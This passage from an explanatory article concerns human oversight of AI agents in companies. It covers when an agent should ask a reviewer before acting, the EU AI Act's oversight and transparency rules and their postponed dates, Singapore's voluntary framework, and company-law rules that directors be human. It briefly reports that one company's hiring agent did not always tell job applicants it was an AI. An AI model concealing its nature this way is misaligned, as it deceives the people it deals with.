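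Some irreversible losses are also so large that expected costs are a poor guide. Suppose a mistake would cost $1 million and a question $10. With a perfect reviewer, an agent that is 99.99% sure should ask, because the expected saving is $100, but it has no reason to ask once it is more than 99.999% sure. Few owners will have enough past cases to tell an error rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. A small firm may also not survive a $1 million loss. It should make the agent ask every time or prevent it from taking the action. GitLab recommends sorting decisions by how much is at stake and whether people can reverse them, which separates such cases before anyone calculates expected costs.

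### What the law requires

The law limits how far a company can leave decisions to agents. The European Union's AI Act sets specific rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

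Neither obligation applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before the original deadline. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay.

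The listed uses include several jobs that agents already do. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions recruitment, task allocation, performance evaluation and decisions to dismiss people. Andon Café's agent hired two baristas in Stockholm. A company that starts using a similar agent for hiring after the 2027 deadline will probably have to assign a competent person to oversee it. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that only handles refunds is not on the list, so these two articles do not require anyone to oversee it.

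Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Andon Market's agent in San Francisco did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI, which would no longer be allowed in the EU. The Act also bans some practices, including most emotion recognition at work, whatever goal the company has set.

These rules concern overseeing agents much more than setting their goals. An employer could appoint a qualified person to watch a hiring agent and still let the agent decide what makes a good employee.

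Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do and setting the points at which a person has to approve an action.

Company law comes closer to requiring human direction. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. NEC can call a group of agents inside one division a board, but in Delaware such a group could not replace the board legally responsible for a corporation.

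Directors can still delegate much of their work, and these rules do not measure how carefully they consider what they sign. A sole director who approved every goal an agent proposed would meet the requirement that directors be human. If the company then harmed someone, a court could examine how the director had supervised it, but nobody would have checked beforehand whether the goal was good.
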